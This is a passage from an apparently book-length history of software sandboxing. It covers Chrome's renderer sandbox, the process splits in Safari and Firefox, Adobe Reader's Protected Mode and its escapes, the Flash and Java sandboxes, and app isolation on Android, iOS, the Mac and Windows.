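On Windows, the screen, the keyboard and other programs' windows have no such list. To keep the renderer away from these, Chrome runs it on a separate, invisible desktop, where its code can't capture the user's screen or record what the user types into other programs. Chrome also puts the renderer in a job object, which applies limits to a group of processes, to stop it from starting new programs or using the clipboard.

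Some existing code didn't work under these rules. The renderer used to load fonts from the system's font folder, which it could no longer open. According to Reis, Barth and Pizano's *Browser Security* (2009), the developers solved this by having the browser kernel load each font first. Windows keeps loaded fonts in a shared cache, where the renderer could read them.

The sandbox also inherited the gaps in Windows. Many USB sticks used the FAT32 file system, which has no access lists, so a hijacked renderer could read and change everything on them. Some software makers carelessly created files or other objects that were open to everyone. On Windows XP, the low-level calls for opening a network connection didn't seem to check permissions, though Barth and colleagues failed to exploit this.

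### What Chrome's sandbox didn't cover

The design aimed to stop attackers from installing lasting malware, recording keystrokes in other programs or stealing files. Barth and colleagues assumed a capable attacker who already knew of an unpatched flaw. The attacker also needed a website and visitors, but both were cheap. A domain name with a certificate and a server cost about $5, and in an earlier experiment Barth and Jackson had attracted a quarter of a million visitors for about $50.

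Attacks on other websites were explicitly out of scope. A hijacked renderer could obtain the user's cookies for every site and the passwords saved in the browser, and it could fetch pages from a company's internal servers. Isolation between websites at this level came only years later. In *Behind Pwn2Own*, an interviewer for Tom's Hardware suggested another attack that would work from inside the sandbox. The attacker's code could alter the next genuine site the user visited to display a fake Flash update notice, and users would then install the malware themselves.

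Plug-ins were a larger gap in Chrome's sandbox. Each ran in its own process, so a crash in Flash wouldn't take down the browser, but by default that process was outside the sandbox and had all the user's rights. Flash used the webcam and microphone, stored its own files and updated itself, which the sandbox would have blocked. Plug-in makers also assumed that each browser would run only one copy of their program, so Chrome couldn't put a copy in each renderer. Chrome had an experimental option to sandbox plug-ins, but it could break them. Few people would have used a browser that couldn't play YouTube videos, so Google left plug-in security to the plug-ins' makers. Internet Explorer on Vista was stronger here because it ran ActiveX controls, including Flash, at the low integrity level. Chrome's developers hoped to sandbox plug-ins later, and eventually did so for Flash.

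### Counting other browsers' flaws

Chrome had no security record of its own, so Barth and colleagues took every flaw patched in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari between July 2007 and July 2008 and asked where in Chrome each would have occurred.

| | Renderer | Browser kernel | Unclassified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 87 | 33 | 9 | 129 |
| Flaws that let an attacker run arbitrary code | 38 | 11 | 5 | 54 |

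The sandbox would have contained 38 renderer flaws, or 70% of the most serious ones. Most of the other 49 would have been just as damaging with the sandbox in place, because they didn't involve the user's files. One in Firefox, for example, revealed the address of the previous page.

Of the 11 serious flaws in the browser kernel, 8 came from passing unchecked input to the operating system. When a user clicks a link that another program handles, such as an email link, the browser asks Windows to open it. If the browser doesn't check the link first, an attacker can include a command in it. Sandboxing the code that handles such links wouldn't help much, since some trusted part of the browser must still make the request. Barth and colleagues concluded that moving more of the browser into the sandbox would have gained little.

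This is better evidence than the line-count estimate for OpenSSH, because Barth and colleagues counted where bugs had actually turned up. The renderer accounted for most of the serious flaws in all three browsers, with 60% in Internet Explorer, 67% in Safari and 79% in Firefox. The unclassified flaws make little difference. Four of the five serious ones involved ActiveX, and since Chrome ran plug-ins outside the sandbox, it is fair to count them as not contained.

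The totals can't show which browser was safest. Internet Explorer had 19 flaws and Firefox 60, but a single Firefox entry could cover 20 or 30 separate bugs, and Microsoft didn't have to publish the bugs its own staff found. The researchers called such counts an imperfect measure.

The 70% is best read as the share of known serious browser flaws that would no longer have been enough on their own for an attack. It doesn't mean that Chrome would have stopped 70% of attacks, because the count excluded flaws in plug-ins such as Flash and QuickTime, which attackers also used. The visitor counter that turned malicious in 2006, for example, first checked which media players each visitor had installed. Attackers also choose which flaws to use. When most of the old ones stop working, they can look harder for the kinds that still work, or for a way out of the sandbox.

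Chrome's design, like OpenSSH's, was tested by a flaw its designers hadn't known about. XML, a format for structured documents, lets one document include text from another address. The XML parser in Chrome's renderer followed such references without checking them, so a malicious page could try to include a private file and read it. The developers discovered this after they had built the sandbox but before the beta. In their test, the browser kernel blocked the request for a file on the disk but fetched pages from other websites for the attacker, as the design allowed.

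### Foresight from other people's attacks

Chrome's sandbox was on by default from the first public release, so it counts as foresight rather than a response to attacks on Chrome. Users can turn it off with a startup option.

But attacks on Chrome were easy to foresee, because users of competing browsers were already suffering them. Barth and colleagues cite both of Google's drive-by studies, and their three goals are mostly to prevent what drive-by malware did. Reis and colleagues remark that every browser had at some point had a bug that let a malicious site take over the user's computer. Chrome also shared code with Safari. Its renderer was built on WebKit, Safari's engine, and 10 of the 38 serious renderer flaws in the count were Safari's.

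Researchers had been building divided browsers since at least 2001, usually with stricter separation than Chrome's, but the stricter rules broke websites. Barth and colleagues point out that one of these designs, the OP browser, couldn't have run Gmail. Chrome gave up some separation to work with existing websites, and passed 99% of WebKit's 10,115 compatibility tests. Unlike established browsers, it also had no existing add-ons to break.

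### Safari and Firefox

Safari 3.1 and Firefox 3, the current versions when Chrome appeared, each ran as a single process with the user's full rights. Internet Explorer 8 had begun putting tabs in separate processes with its first beta in early 2008. Microsoft did this mainly for reliability and speed, and did not change Protected Mode.

Apple split Safari into separate processes in the summer of 2011, with version 5.1. Mac OS X had included a suitable sandbox since 2007, but Safari had no separate process to run in it. Google had split Chrome in the browser's own code, on top of the WebKit engine, whereas Apple built the split into a new version of the engine, WebKit2, so that other programs using the engine could have it too. This was a bigger job, which probably explains part of the delay. Apple announced WebKit2 in April 2010. On the new Mac OS X Lion, the Safari process that handled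 web pages ran in the sandbox.

Firefox took five years longer. Its maker, Mozilla, started the Electrolysis project in 2009 to split the browser into multiple processes. Mozilla moved plug-ins into their own process in June 2010, with Firefox 3.6.4, according to its *Electrolysis/Archive*. It paused the rest of the desktop work in 2011 and resumed it in 2013, according to Ars Technica's *Mozilla sets plan to dump Firefox add-ons, move to Chrome-like extensions* (2015).

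Mozilla ranked a more responsive interface first among the project's goals and "preparation for sandboxing" sixth, just after protection against crashes. But the developers knew how serious the security risk was. In December 2013 Bill McCloskey, who worked on the project, said that anyone who discovered an exploitable bug in Firefox could take over users' computers, according to a news report reposted by Hamro ICT (2013).

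The biggest obstacle was Firefox's add-ons, which were also one of its main attractions. They used the same internal machinery as the browser itself, known as XUL and XPCOM, and could change almost anything. An add-on could read or alter an open page directly because the two shared a process. It could also open files on the disk. McCloskey argued that sandboxing a single-process browser made no sense when its add-ons regularly needed the file system. Microsoft had solved a similar problem by confining add-ons in the same sandbox as the page and redirecting their writes, but that was possible partly because Protected Mode did not restrict reading.

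Once Firefox moved pages to a separate process, add-ons could no longer access the objects in a page directly. Mozilla's *Electrolysis/Extension Compatibility*, an early planning page, warned that add-ons relying on this access would stop working without special help. Mozilla therefore provided stand-ins for the missing objects, called CPOWs. When an add-on used a CPOW, Firefox sent a message to the page's process and waited for the answer. An add-on that read a thousand items from a page could cause a thousand waits, and each one blocked the main process, which ran the whole interface. In *On unsafe CPOW usage*, Conley blamed CPOWs for much of the sluggishness that testers had noticed. Supporting old add-ons in this way was undermining the project's first goal.

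Mozilla's *The Future of Developing Firefox Add-ons* (August 2015) announced a new add-on system, WebExtensions, largely compatible with Chrome's, and an approximate timetable for ending the old one. Add-on developers were unhappy. In a comment on Mozilla's *The “Why” of Electrolysis* (2016), one called the change "the next round of Firefox ecosystem destruction". Dan Callahan of Mozilla replied that forests sometimes need "a bit of controlled burning".

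Mozilla had hoped to turn on multiprocess Firefox for everyone in December 2015, but add-ons delayed it. The rollout began in August 2016 with Firefox 48, at first for only 1% of eligible users. People whose add-ons Mozilla hadn't yet cleared stayed on the single-process version. In June 2017, Firefox 54 began spreading pages over as many as four processes. Callahan explained in a comment on Mozilla's *Firefox 54* (2017) that certain add-ons could still turn off multiprocess mode, which further delayed protection for the people who used them.

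A sandbox needs both a separate process and restrictions on what that process can do. Mozilla added the restrictions on the page's process in stages from 2016 on, tightening them as it found out what they broke.

The old add-ons stopped working with Firefox 57 in November 2017, nine years after Chrome's first release. Almost three years later, enough users were still upset that David Teller, a Mozilla engineer, wrote *Why Did Mozilla Remove XUL Add-ons?* (2020). The work of maintaining the old system, he wrote, had "progressively killed any effort to make Firefox secure, fast or to try new things".

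## Document readers and plug-ins: Adobe Reader, Flash and Java

Like single-process browsers, Adobe's free PDF viewer, Reader, was vulnerable because it parsed untrusted files in one process with all the user's rights. Browsers often opened these files as soon as someone clicked a link. Besides text and pictures, a PDF can contain 3D models, attached files, Flash animations and JavaScript, and Reader had code to handle all of them.

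### Seven zero-days in two years

In 2009 attackers exploited four flaws in Reader before Adobe had fixed them. In February, Adobe (2009) acknowledged reports of attacks on the first. The second, in July, affected the component that played Flash content inside PDFs, according to Fortinet's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Adobe Acrobat APSA09-03*. An October entry in JVNRSS, a Japanese collection of security notices, mentions targeted attacks using the third. Adobe confirmed the fourth in December, according to a similar record from JVN (2010).

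Carsten Eiram of the security company Secunia also counted four that year. The December flaw was in a JavaScript media-playing function that kept using an object after deleting it from memory. Eiram advised people to turn off JavaScript in Reader, where it was on by default. Adobe released a fix on 12 January 2010, about a month after the first known attacks, according to Qualys' *Adobe Patches 0-day Flaw Used In Stealth Attacks* (2010).

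At least three more followed in 2010. Adobe (2010) reported attacks on Reader's Flash component in June, its September advisory covered a flaw in Reader itself, and its October advisory covered the Flash component again. All the known attacks in October were on Reader and its paid counterpart, Acrobat, although Flash Player had the same flaw. By mid-November Adobe had updated Reader seven times that year. Six of those updates were emergency fixes or scheduled ones released early, as Computerwoche's *Adobe launches 'sandboxed' Reader X* (2010) reported.

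Adobe announced a sandbox for Reader, called Protected Mode, on 20 July 2010, after five of these seven zero-days. Krebs on Security (2010) reported that day that, by the security company McAfee's count, Reader accounted for about 28% of known software exploits in the first quarter. In *Adobe Reader to Get Sandboxing Security Technology* (Prince, 2010), Brad Arkin, Adobe's head of product security and privacy, said that most attacks of the previous two years had used a memory error to run code, which then installed software or did other harm. Adobe wanted the sandbox to make that second step much harder, even when an attacker had found a flaw that Adobe hadn't.

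Arkin told Krebs on Security that the sandbox covered only Windows at first because every real attack Adobe had heard of was on Windows. Adobe cited earlier attacks to explain both the sandbox and its limits, which makes Reader the clearest case so far of incidents driving adoption.

Reader X shipped in November 2010 with Protected Mode on by default. Users can turn it off, and Adobe's *Sandbox Protections* describes a few situations in which they might want to.

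### Splitting a finished program

Chrome's developers had divided their browser before it had any users. Adobe had to divide a program whose features people already relied on, and Computerworld thought the result looked more like a redesign than an addition. The sandboxed process parses PDFs and images, runs JavaScript, and draws fonts and 3D models, according to eWeek's *Adobe Reader X Security Sandbox Expected to Come in Weeks*. A broker with the user's normal rights runs beside it. Computer Weekly's *Sandboxing for secure app development* lists what the broker would do on request:

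- write to the user's temporary folder;
- save Reader's own preferences in the registry, the Windows settings database;
- start a helper program for shared document reviews;
- open an attachment that isn't a PDF in the program that normally handles it.

The last item shows how a necessary feature can weaken a sandbox. If a PDF contains a Word document and the user opens it, the sandboxed process can't start Word, so it sends the broker a request to do so. The broker checks its policy and starts Word, which then parses the attacker's file outside Reader's sandbox.

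Reader's process has a restricted token and a job object, like Chrome's renderer, but its token is looser. The token's second list of identities includes broad groups such as "Everyone" (Computer Weekly), while Chrome's has only the NULL user. A hijacked Reader process could therefore open anything Windows makes available to those groups. Reader's Protected Mode also worked on Windows XP (Prince, 2010, *Adobe Reader X Sandboxing Security Technology Arrives*), which Internet Explorer's Protected Mode never did.

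The first version stopped the sandboxed process from changing files, altering the registry or starting programs, but still let it read the user's documents. Didier Stevens, a Belgian researcher who had found several flaws in Reader, told Krebs on Security that he had at first expected malicious code to get around this easily by inserting itself into another program and writing files from there. He changed his mind when he read that the sandbox also blocked interference with other processes. He still worried about the broker, because an attacker who could mislead it would escape the sandbox.

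The more obvious gap was that the sandbox did not at first restrict reading. An interviewee in Help Net Security's *Q&A* pointed out that malicious code could run inside the sandbox and send out "all your secrets". Microsoft had made the same choice with Internet Explorer 7, which had the same weakness against data theft. Adobe began to restrict reading with Reader XI in October 2012.

Adobe had help from two companies that had their own sandboxes. According to Dark Reading's *Upcoming security feature for Adobe Reader puts PDFs in protected mode*, Adobe worked with the Microsoft Office security team and the Chrome team, and based the design on Microsoft's technique for sandboxing on Windows. David LeBlanc of Microsoft (2010) wrote that Office and Adobe "compete on many fronts" but set this aside to protect the customers they shared. Microsoft also stood to benefit because most victims of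 attacks on Reader were Windows users.

LeBlanc compared Protected Mode to Protected View, which Microsoft had just introduced in Office 2010. Protected View opens a document from the internet or an email attachment in a sandboxed, read-only window. If the user clicks "Enable Editing", Office reopens the document with normal rights. This design is simpler than Reader's because a read-only viewer needs very little from a broker. However, an attacker can write "click Enable Editing to see this invoice" in the document. Reader's Protected Mode stays on no matter what the user clicks in the document.

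Neither design satisfied people who thought the programs did too much. Lucas Lundgren, a security expert quoted in Dark Reading's *What Adobe's New PDF Sandbox Really Means For Attackers* (2010), called Reader's sandbox an "emergency" measure and wanted Adobe to simplify PDF and Reader first. Several readers of Krebs on Security asked why a document viewer needed JavaScript at all. Removing JavaScript would have eliminated the December 2009 flaw, and removing Flash would have eliminated three more of the seven. But removing them would also have broken interactive forms and other documents that businesses used. No one could predict which features attackers would exploit next, and the sandbox covered flaws in all of them.

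### Did attacks on PDFs fall because of the sandbox?

Adobe's sandbox appeared to produce results quickly. IBM (2012) found that disclosures of serious flaws in PDF and Office software fell sharply in the first half of 2012, and was "confident that there is a strong relationship" between the PDF decline and Reader X. Clinton McFadden, operations manager for IBM's security researchers, said that exploitation had also fallen and that breaking out of the sandbox had become "far too expensive" (Kerner, *IBM*, 2012).

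The figures in IBM's report count disclosed flaws, though, and a sandbox doesn't remove flaws. IBM attributed the drop to attackers and researchers having less reason to look for PDF flaws once a single flaw no longer gave them control of the computer. There may also have been fewer flaws left to find. In 2009 Adobe had started reviewing old code when it updated its programs, and *Sandboxes a Bright Spot as Flaws Trend Higher* (Lemos, 2012) credited better development methods for the decline in flaws across major products. The drop in Office flaws doesn't help distinguish between these explanations, because Office 2010 also had a sandbox.

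Exploits were also becoming rarer in general. IBM counted 1,280 fully working public exploits for all kinds of software in 2010 and 778 in 2011, a fall of 39%, which it attributed to changes in how companies built software. Memory protections that make exploits harder to write had become common in these years, so some of the decline in PDF exploits would probably have happened without a sandbox. But IBM also reported that in 2011 public exploits fell for browsers and document viewers but not for multimedia players. That fits the sandbox explanation, since few media players had one, though the categories are broad and the comparison is rough.

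Faster updates are another possible cause. Adobe turned on silent updating for Reader about three months before it announced the sandbox. This must have protected many people against old flaws, which criminals often used because so many computers still had them. But silent updating can't explain a fall in new disclosures, and it doesn't stop a zero-day.

In October 2010, experts told Dark Reading that attackers might turn to Java plug-ins if Reader became too difficult, and by 2012 Java was among attackers' favorite targets. Arkin had said, "We're hoping the bad guys will go elsewhere." If attackers left Reader because of the sandbox, it worked for Adobe, but people who had both programs gained less than the PDF figures suggest. Java also appealed to attackers for other reasons, so some would probably have switched to it even without the Reader sandbox.

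The best evidence comes from an unpatched flaw in both Reader 9 and Reader X, which attackers exploited in Reader 9 in December 2011. Adobe judged that Protected Mode would stop the exploit in Reader X, so it rushed out a fix for Reader 9 and left Reader X until its regular update in January. The sandbox protected users and gave Adobe more time to release the fix. Protected Mode probably caused part of the wider decline too, but we can't tell how much from IBM's figures.

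### The first escape

IBM's researchers found a way to escape the Reader X sandbox in 2011. The first confirmed escape in a real attack came in February 2013, some 27 months after Reader X appeared. Threatpost reported that the security company FireEye had discovered emails, mostly in Italian, with a PDF that pretended to be a Turkish visa application form. Kaspersky Lab confirmed that the attack, which used two flaws, worked against the latest Reader on a fully updated Windows 7 computer. Adobe (2013) published a warning on 13 February and released fixes a week later.

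Before Reader X, one flaw had been enough for each of the seven attacks. This attack needed an exploit chain, and its targets were few and carefully chosen. Lilly's *Zero-Day Exploit Thwarts Adobe Reader's Sandbox Technology* reports that a Kaspersky Lab researcher compared the attack's sophistication to that of Duqu, spyware related to the Stuxnet worm. The absence of earlier escapes is weaker evidence of the sandbox's effectiveness than it looks, because attackers could simply target the many people who still used Reader 9.

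The attack also drew attention to Protected View, a stricter sandbox in Reader XI for Windows that most users weren't using. It was a read-only mode like Office's Protected View, and Adobe called it a "super-sandbox". It blocked the attack, but Adobe had left it off by default, and Eugene Kaspersky, the head of Kaspersky Lab, was among those who criticized this, according to Dark Reading's *Adobe Zero-Day Attack Bypasses Sandbox*. Adobe told people to turn it on until the fix was ready.

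Attackers could also escape the sandbox by attacking Windows instead of the broker. In late 2013 they combined a flaw in Reader with one in Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, as Lemos (2013) reported in *Cyber-Attack Dodges Sandbox to Hit Adobe Reader, Windows XP*. Adobe could improve its broker, but its sandbox still depended on the Windows kernel, and many customers were still running old versions.

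### Flash: sandboxed, then withdrawn

Flash Player was harder to confine than a PDF viewer, both for the reasons that had kept it outside Chrome's sandbox at first and because it had to work in several companies' browsers. Google removed one obstacle in 2010 by including Flash in Chrome, so that the browser could update Flash instead of Flash having to update itself. Late that year Google and Adobe introduced a sandboxed version, one of the examples in Threatpost's *The Year of the Sandbox*. Attackers had already exploited Flash Player that June, so here too the sandbox came after attacks.

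Firefox users got a Flash sandbox only in 2012, when Flash Player 11.3 added one on Windows Vista and later. Meanwhile, Google moved Flash to a new plug-in interface called Pepper. Through Pepper, Flash got services from the browser that it had previously got from the operating system, so Chrome could confine it more tightly. Users' protection therefore depended on their browser, even though the Flash files were the same. In 2012, IBM researchers found two ways around the sandbox in Chrome's version of Flash.

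Attackers kept finding flaws in Flash for years. In July 2015 someone leaked the files of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments, which included working exploits for previously unknown Flash flaws. Mozilla responded by temporarily blocking Flash in Firefox. Browser makers then gradually made Flash harder to run, while websites replaced it with video and animation features built into the browser.

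In 2017 Adobe announced that it would stop supporting Flash at the end of 2020, saying that open web standards had become good enough to replace it. Adobe also blocked Flash content from running in the player from 12 January 2021. Sandboxing had made Flash safer to keep using for another decade, but users could get rid of its flaws only by giving it up.

### Java: a sandbox from the start

Java had a sandbox long before Reader or Flash did. Sun Microsystems announced the language in 1995, and one of its main attractions was the applet, a small program that a web page could send to a visitor's computer. Sun showed foresight by the standard of the four dates, because it knew that people would run strangers' code and included the Security Manager in the first release. The Security Manager kept applets away from files and most of the network.

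Like other sandboxes built into a language runtime, the Security Manager worked inside the same process as the code it confined. An applet could reach the outside world only through Java's standard library. When an applet asked to open a file, this happened:

1. The applet called a method, a named piece of code, in the library.
2. Before opening the file, the method asked the Security Manager for permission.
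3. The Security Manager allowed the request if the code came from the user's own computer and refused it if it came from the web.

*JEP 411* (2021), a proposal from OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, explains that this was manageable because Java 1.0 had only eight packages of library code. Java 1.1 added database connections, remote calls between programs and much else. Sun also let digitally signed applets have the same access as local programs if the user trusted the applets. In Java 1.2, Sun replaced the simple division with detailed permissions for each piece of code, following the principle of least privilege.

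From then on, the Security Manager checked all the code in the chain of calls that had led to a request. If an applet called a library method that called another method that opened a file, all three needed permission. This stopped an applet from using trusted code to open a file for it, but it also stopped harmless requests. *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024) gives the example of a program that requests the current time. The library must read a file of time zones, which the program may not have permission to read, so the library has to make the Security Manager consider only the library's own permissions.

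By 2024 more than 1,000 library methods had to check permissions, and more than 1,200 had to raise their own privileges in this way. A forgotten check, or a privileged method that did slightly more than its programmer intended, could give an applet access it should not have had. Reader's broker also had to withstand hostile requests, but it accepted only a few kinds of request, while the Security Manager's checks were spread through a library that grew with every release.

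Attackers found these mistakes repeatedly in 2012 and 2013. Flashback, a piece of Mac malware, spread through Java flaws in early 2012 and infected as many as 600,000 computers, by some estimates IBM cites. In August 2012 and January 2013, criminals exploited Java flaws that Oracle, which had bought Sun, had not yet fixed. After the January attacks, the US Department of Homeland Security advised people to disable Java in their browsers. In February, Facebook and Apple disclosed that attackers had used a Java flaw to infect employees' computers.

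Several of these exploits used trusted library code to switch off the Security Manager. The applet then had all the user's rights, because the operating system put no sandbox around the Java process. IBM gave this as one reason for Java's popularity with attackers. It also noted that Java ran on many systems, and that Java exploits were very reliable and didn't have to defeat the memory protections in modern operating systems. A mistake in a permission check can usually be exploited the same way on every computer, so attackers could use much of the same code on Windows and Macs.

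The Security Manager outlasted the applets it was meant for:

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Sun releases Java 1.0 with the Security Manager |
| 2017 | Java 9 marks applets as outdated |
| 2018 | Oracle drops the browser plug-in from its Java 11 development kit |
| 2021 | Java 17 marks the Security Manager for removal |
| 2025 | Java 24 disables it permanently |

Some server programs also used the Security Manager. Elasticsearch, a search engine, made it work by shipping with its own list of permissions, but OpenJDK found that few others did. A developer who wanted to limit which files a program could read also had to work out every other permission it needed, for its own code and for every library it used. The checks slowed programs down, and the Security Manager was off by default for anything started from the command line. Mullan and Buckley write that most of the few applications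 that turned it on granted all permissions to their code. Hardly anyone complained when Java 17 began warning that the feature would be removed.

Sun had good reasons to build Java's sandbox into the library. It wanted applets to run on every system, and Windows 95 had no file permissions that a process sandbox could have used. Planning ahead gave Java a sandbox on the first day, but every new feature made the sandbox harder to check, and developers couldn't replace it without changing hundreds of classes. Adobe added Reader's sandbox much later, when Reader was already under attack, but by then Windows could enforce limits from outside the process, so a mistake in Reader's PDF code didn't remove them.

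Mullan and Buckley now advise developers to confine Java programs the same way as any other program, with containers, virtual machines or operating-system sandboxes. Disabling the Security Manager allowed OpenJDK to delete more than 50,000 lines of code, including tests.

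## Phones, app stores and cloud hosts: isolation imposed by the platform

Sun confined Java applets because it expected people to run strangers' programs. Phone makers and cloud companies depend on such programs for their business. They also control the systems that run them, so they can require every program to run in a sandbox, even if its author finds that inconvenient.

### Two phones and two browser flaws

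The first iPhone, released in June 2007, had almost no isolation between programs. Apple kept other companies' programs off the phone and removed risky features, such as Flash in the browser, from its own. But Miller, Honoroff and Mason reported in *Security Evaluation of Apple's iPhone* (2007) that every process handling network data ran as the superuser. They built a web page that took over the phone's browser and sent the owner's text messages, contacts, call history and voicemail to their server. They advised Apple to run apps under an account without special rights and to use chroot to stop each app from reaching the others' data.

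In October 2007 Steve Jobs announced in a letter that Apple would open the iPhone to outside apps. He wrote that providing an open platform while protecting users from malware meant doing "two diametrically opposed things at once" (TidBITS, *Steve Jobs’s iPhone SDK Letter*, 2007). He mentioned viruses that had already spread between other makers' phones, and called Nokia's demand for digitally signed apps "a step in the right direction". He promised an "advanced system" to protect users but didn't mention a sandbox.

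Google's Android reached customers a year later, on the T-Mobile G1. In August 2008, before the phone went on sale, the Android Security Team (2008) wrote that it was trying to balance "open development and user choice" with the needs of a consumer device, and that more security flaws were inevitable. Rich Cannings, Android's security lead, explained in MIT Technology Review's *Making Android More Secure* (2009) that Google wanted to limit what attackers could do once they had broken in. Web browsers already kept one site from reading another's data, and Google copied the idea by treating each app as a separate user of the phone.

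Google's *Android Security Paper 2024* (2024) adds that Google considered relying on a gatekeeper to approve apps, as other phone platforms did, but wanted people to be able to install apps from anywhere. Google also rejected confining apps through a language runtime, as Java did, because games and other demanding apps needed to run native code. This account was written 16 years after Android's launch and may simplify the original discussions, but it matches what the security team said at the time.

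Android's sandbox had its first public test two days before the G1 launched. On 20 October 2008, Charlie Miller and his colleagues told Google that they could take over the phone's browser through a flaw in an open-source component. The component's developers had already fixed the flaw, but Google had shipped an old version. According to Independent Security Evaluators' *Exploiting Android* (2008), an attacker could get the browser's cookies and saved passwords but couldn't dial the phone or control its other functions. With the same company's iPhone browser exploit, an attacker could have taken any data on the phone.

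Miller thought Google relied too heavily on this one defense, because a flaw in the operating system could remove the isolation between apps. He also pointed out that Google couldn't update the phones itself. The first time he reported a bug in Android, Google fixed its source code the same day, but owners had to wait for T-Mobile to send out the update.

Android sandboxed apps from its first phone, so Google acted with foresight, helped by the web's long experience with untrusted pages. Whether Apple did the same is less clear. Cult of Mac reported that iPhone update 1.1.3, in early 2008, moved most major apps from the superuser's account to a single shared one, which still left them exposed to each other. In October 2008 Independent Security Evaluators wrote that the iPhone had no app sandbox like Android's. Their evidence came from Apple's own browser, so it doesn't settle when Apple began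 to confine other companies' apps. Jobs's letter suggests that Apple, too, was worried by attacks on other phones. Both companies made their sandboxes mandatory for app developers.

### How an app gets a photo

Suppose a messaging app wants to send one of the user's photos. On a recent Android phone, this happens:

1. When the user installs the app, Android gives it its own user ID and a private folder. The app runs in its own process under that ID.
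2. The app can't open the camera's folder directly, so it asks MediaStore, the system service that manages photos, videos and music.
3. The kernel tells the service which user ID sent the request, so the app can't pose as another app.
4. The service checks whether that ID has permission to read photos. If it doesn't, the app can have Android ask the user.
5. If the user agrees, the service opens the photo and passes the app a file descriptor, much as OpenSSH's monitor hands over a terminal.

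An Android app's permission to read photos can cover the whole collection. An app that needs only one file can instead ask Android to show the system's file picker, and then gets only what the user picks. Chrome's upload window had worked the same way since 2008.

Early versions of Android asked for permissions only once, when the user installed the app. Cannings defended this by saying that people who see too many warnings stop reading them. But a user who objected to one permission had to do without the app. Since Android 6.0, apps have asked for sensitive permissions while running.

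Separate user IDs also left gaps. *The Android Platform Security Model (2023)* notes that processes running under the system's own ID were exempt from permission checks. A careless developer could also make an app's files readable by every other app. The Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* lists the layers Google added. Android 5.0 used SELinux, a set of kernel rules that programs can't override, to separate apps from the system. Android 8.0 added a filter on system calls, and Android 9 gave each app its own SELinux sandbox, which stopped apps from opening their files to everyone. These layers address part of Miller's objection, but an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw can still get past them all.

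Apple's sandbox uses Seatbelt, which Apple introduced on the Mac in 2007. A Seatbelt profile is a list of rules about what a process may do, such as which files it may read. The kernel checks each request from the process against the profile and allows or refuses it. Developers can't write their own profiles for iPhone apps, according to *Sandboxing on macOS*. They can only request entitlements, which are specific extra rights recorded in the app's digital signature. Changing the entitlements afterwards would invalidate the signature.

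An iPhone app gets a home folder at a random location and can reach other data only through services that iOS provides, according to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*. To get a photo, a messaging app has iOS show the photo picker, which runs in another process. The user sees the whole library, but iOS gives the app only the chosen picture. To browse the library itself, the app needs the user's permission.

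### The Mac App Store rule

Apple tried to bring the same approach to the Mac. Blochberger, Rieck and colleagues (2019) report in *State of the Sandbox* that Apple at first used Seatbelt almost only for its own system processes, because the language for writing profiles was undocumented. In 2011 Apple introduced the App Sandbox, which builds a profile from chosen entitlements. About 50 are now available. The Eclectic Light Company's *sandboxes* (2026) gives the example of an image editor, which would need an entitlement to open and save files the user selects. The system draws the file selection window, and the app can't alter it.

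On the Mac, an app starts without a sandbox. The dynamic linker, the code that loads a program's libraries, checks for the sandbox entitlement. If the app has it, the linker has the sandbox profile built and calls the kernel to apply it before the app's own code runs. This step is a weak point because the linker runs inside the app's process. Blochberger and colleagues found 17 apps that had the entitlement but ran without a sandbox. Apple closed the gap in 2018. On the iPhone, the kernel enforces the sandbox and stops an app that lacks one.

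Apple planned to require the sandbox for all apps in its Mac App Store from November 2011, but moved the deadline to March 2012 and then to 1 June, according to MacRumors' *Apple Extends Deadline for Sandboxing of Mac App Store Apps* (2012). The rule applied to new apps. Existing ones could stay and receive bug fixes, according to Apple's *FAQs on App Sandboxing*. Apple told developers that the sandbox would contain the damage if an attacker took over their app.

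Many useful Mac programs did things that the sandbox forbade. MacStories named TextExpander and Keyboard Maestro, which work in the background and act on other programs. Atlassian's *Between a rock and a hard place* (2012) explains in detail why Sourcetree, a free program for managing source code, left the store:

- Sourcetree showed the state of all the user's code repositories in one list. In the sandbox, it lost access to most of them every time it restarted.
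- It used the SSH keys in the user's home folder, but the sandbox gave it a different home folder. Apple's tool for bringing files in moved them instead of copying them, so in a test the keys disappeared from their original place.
- Users could no longer type or paste the path of a folder. They had to find it in the system's window.
- Sourcetree could open the Terminal program at the right folder by sending it a command. The sandbox blocked such commands.

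The last restriction was hard to avoid, since an app that can send commands to Terminal can do almost anything the user can. The others arose because Apple designed the sandbox around programs that open one document at a time. Apple fixed some of them. Just after Atlassian's post appeared, it published a way for apps to keep access to files after a restart. It also offered temporary exceptions, but said it would withdraw them at some point, and Atlassian didn't want to depend on them. Atlassian still called sandboxing "fundamentally" a good idea.

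The email program Postbox left the store too. The developer Marco Arment argued in *The Mac App Store's future of irrelevance* (2012) that Apple had misjudged its position, because Mac developers could sell their programs elsewhere. He had once bought from the store whenever he could, even at a higher price. Now he couldn't trust that an app would still be there a year later, so he expected to buy directly from the developer. Some programs later returned, including the text editor BBEdit in April 2019, according to the index *Posts Tagged "Sandboxing"*.

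Two studies show how much difference the rule made. Blochberger and colleagues collected free apps from the Mac App Store and programs from MacUpdate, an independent download site. *R+R*, by Pastukhova, Synytsia and Stulova, repeated the work five years later and added open-source programs. Both teams started each app and checked whether it was really running in a sandbox.

| Source of the apps | Sandboxed, 2019 study | Sandboxed, 2024 study |
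|---|---|---|
| Mac App Store | 93.5% | 99.1% |
| MacUpdate | 10.9% | 26.1% |
| Open-source programs | Not studied | 17.8% |

Pastukhova and colleagues suggest that Apple's rule has also influenced developers outside the store. The rise on MacUpdate is weak evidence, because the first study had 4,672 programs from the site and the second only 564. The 27 apps that were in both the Mac App Store and MacUpdate are more telling. Twelve were sandboxed in both versions, 14 only in the store version and one in neither. So about half of these developers had a working sandboxed version and still released an unsandboxed one where Apple's rule didn't apply.

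### Windows, and why phones were different

Microsoft tried something similar in October 2012 with Windows 8 and its new app store. Store apps ran in an AppContainer, a sandbox that gives each app its own identity. When an app tries to open a file, Windows checks that both the user and the app have access, much like the double check on Chrome's renderer. Apps declare any extra capabilities they need, such as internet access, and a broker opens the files the user picks.

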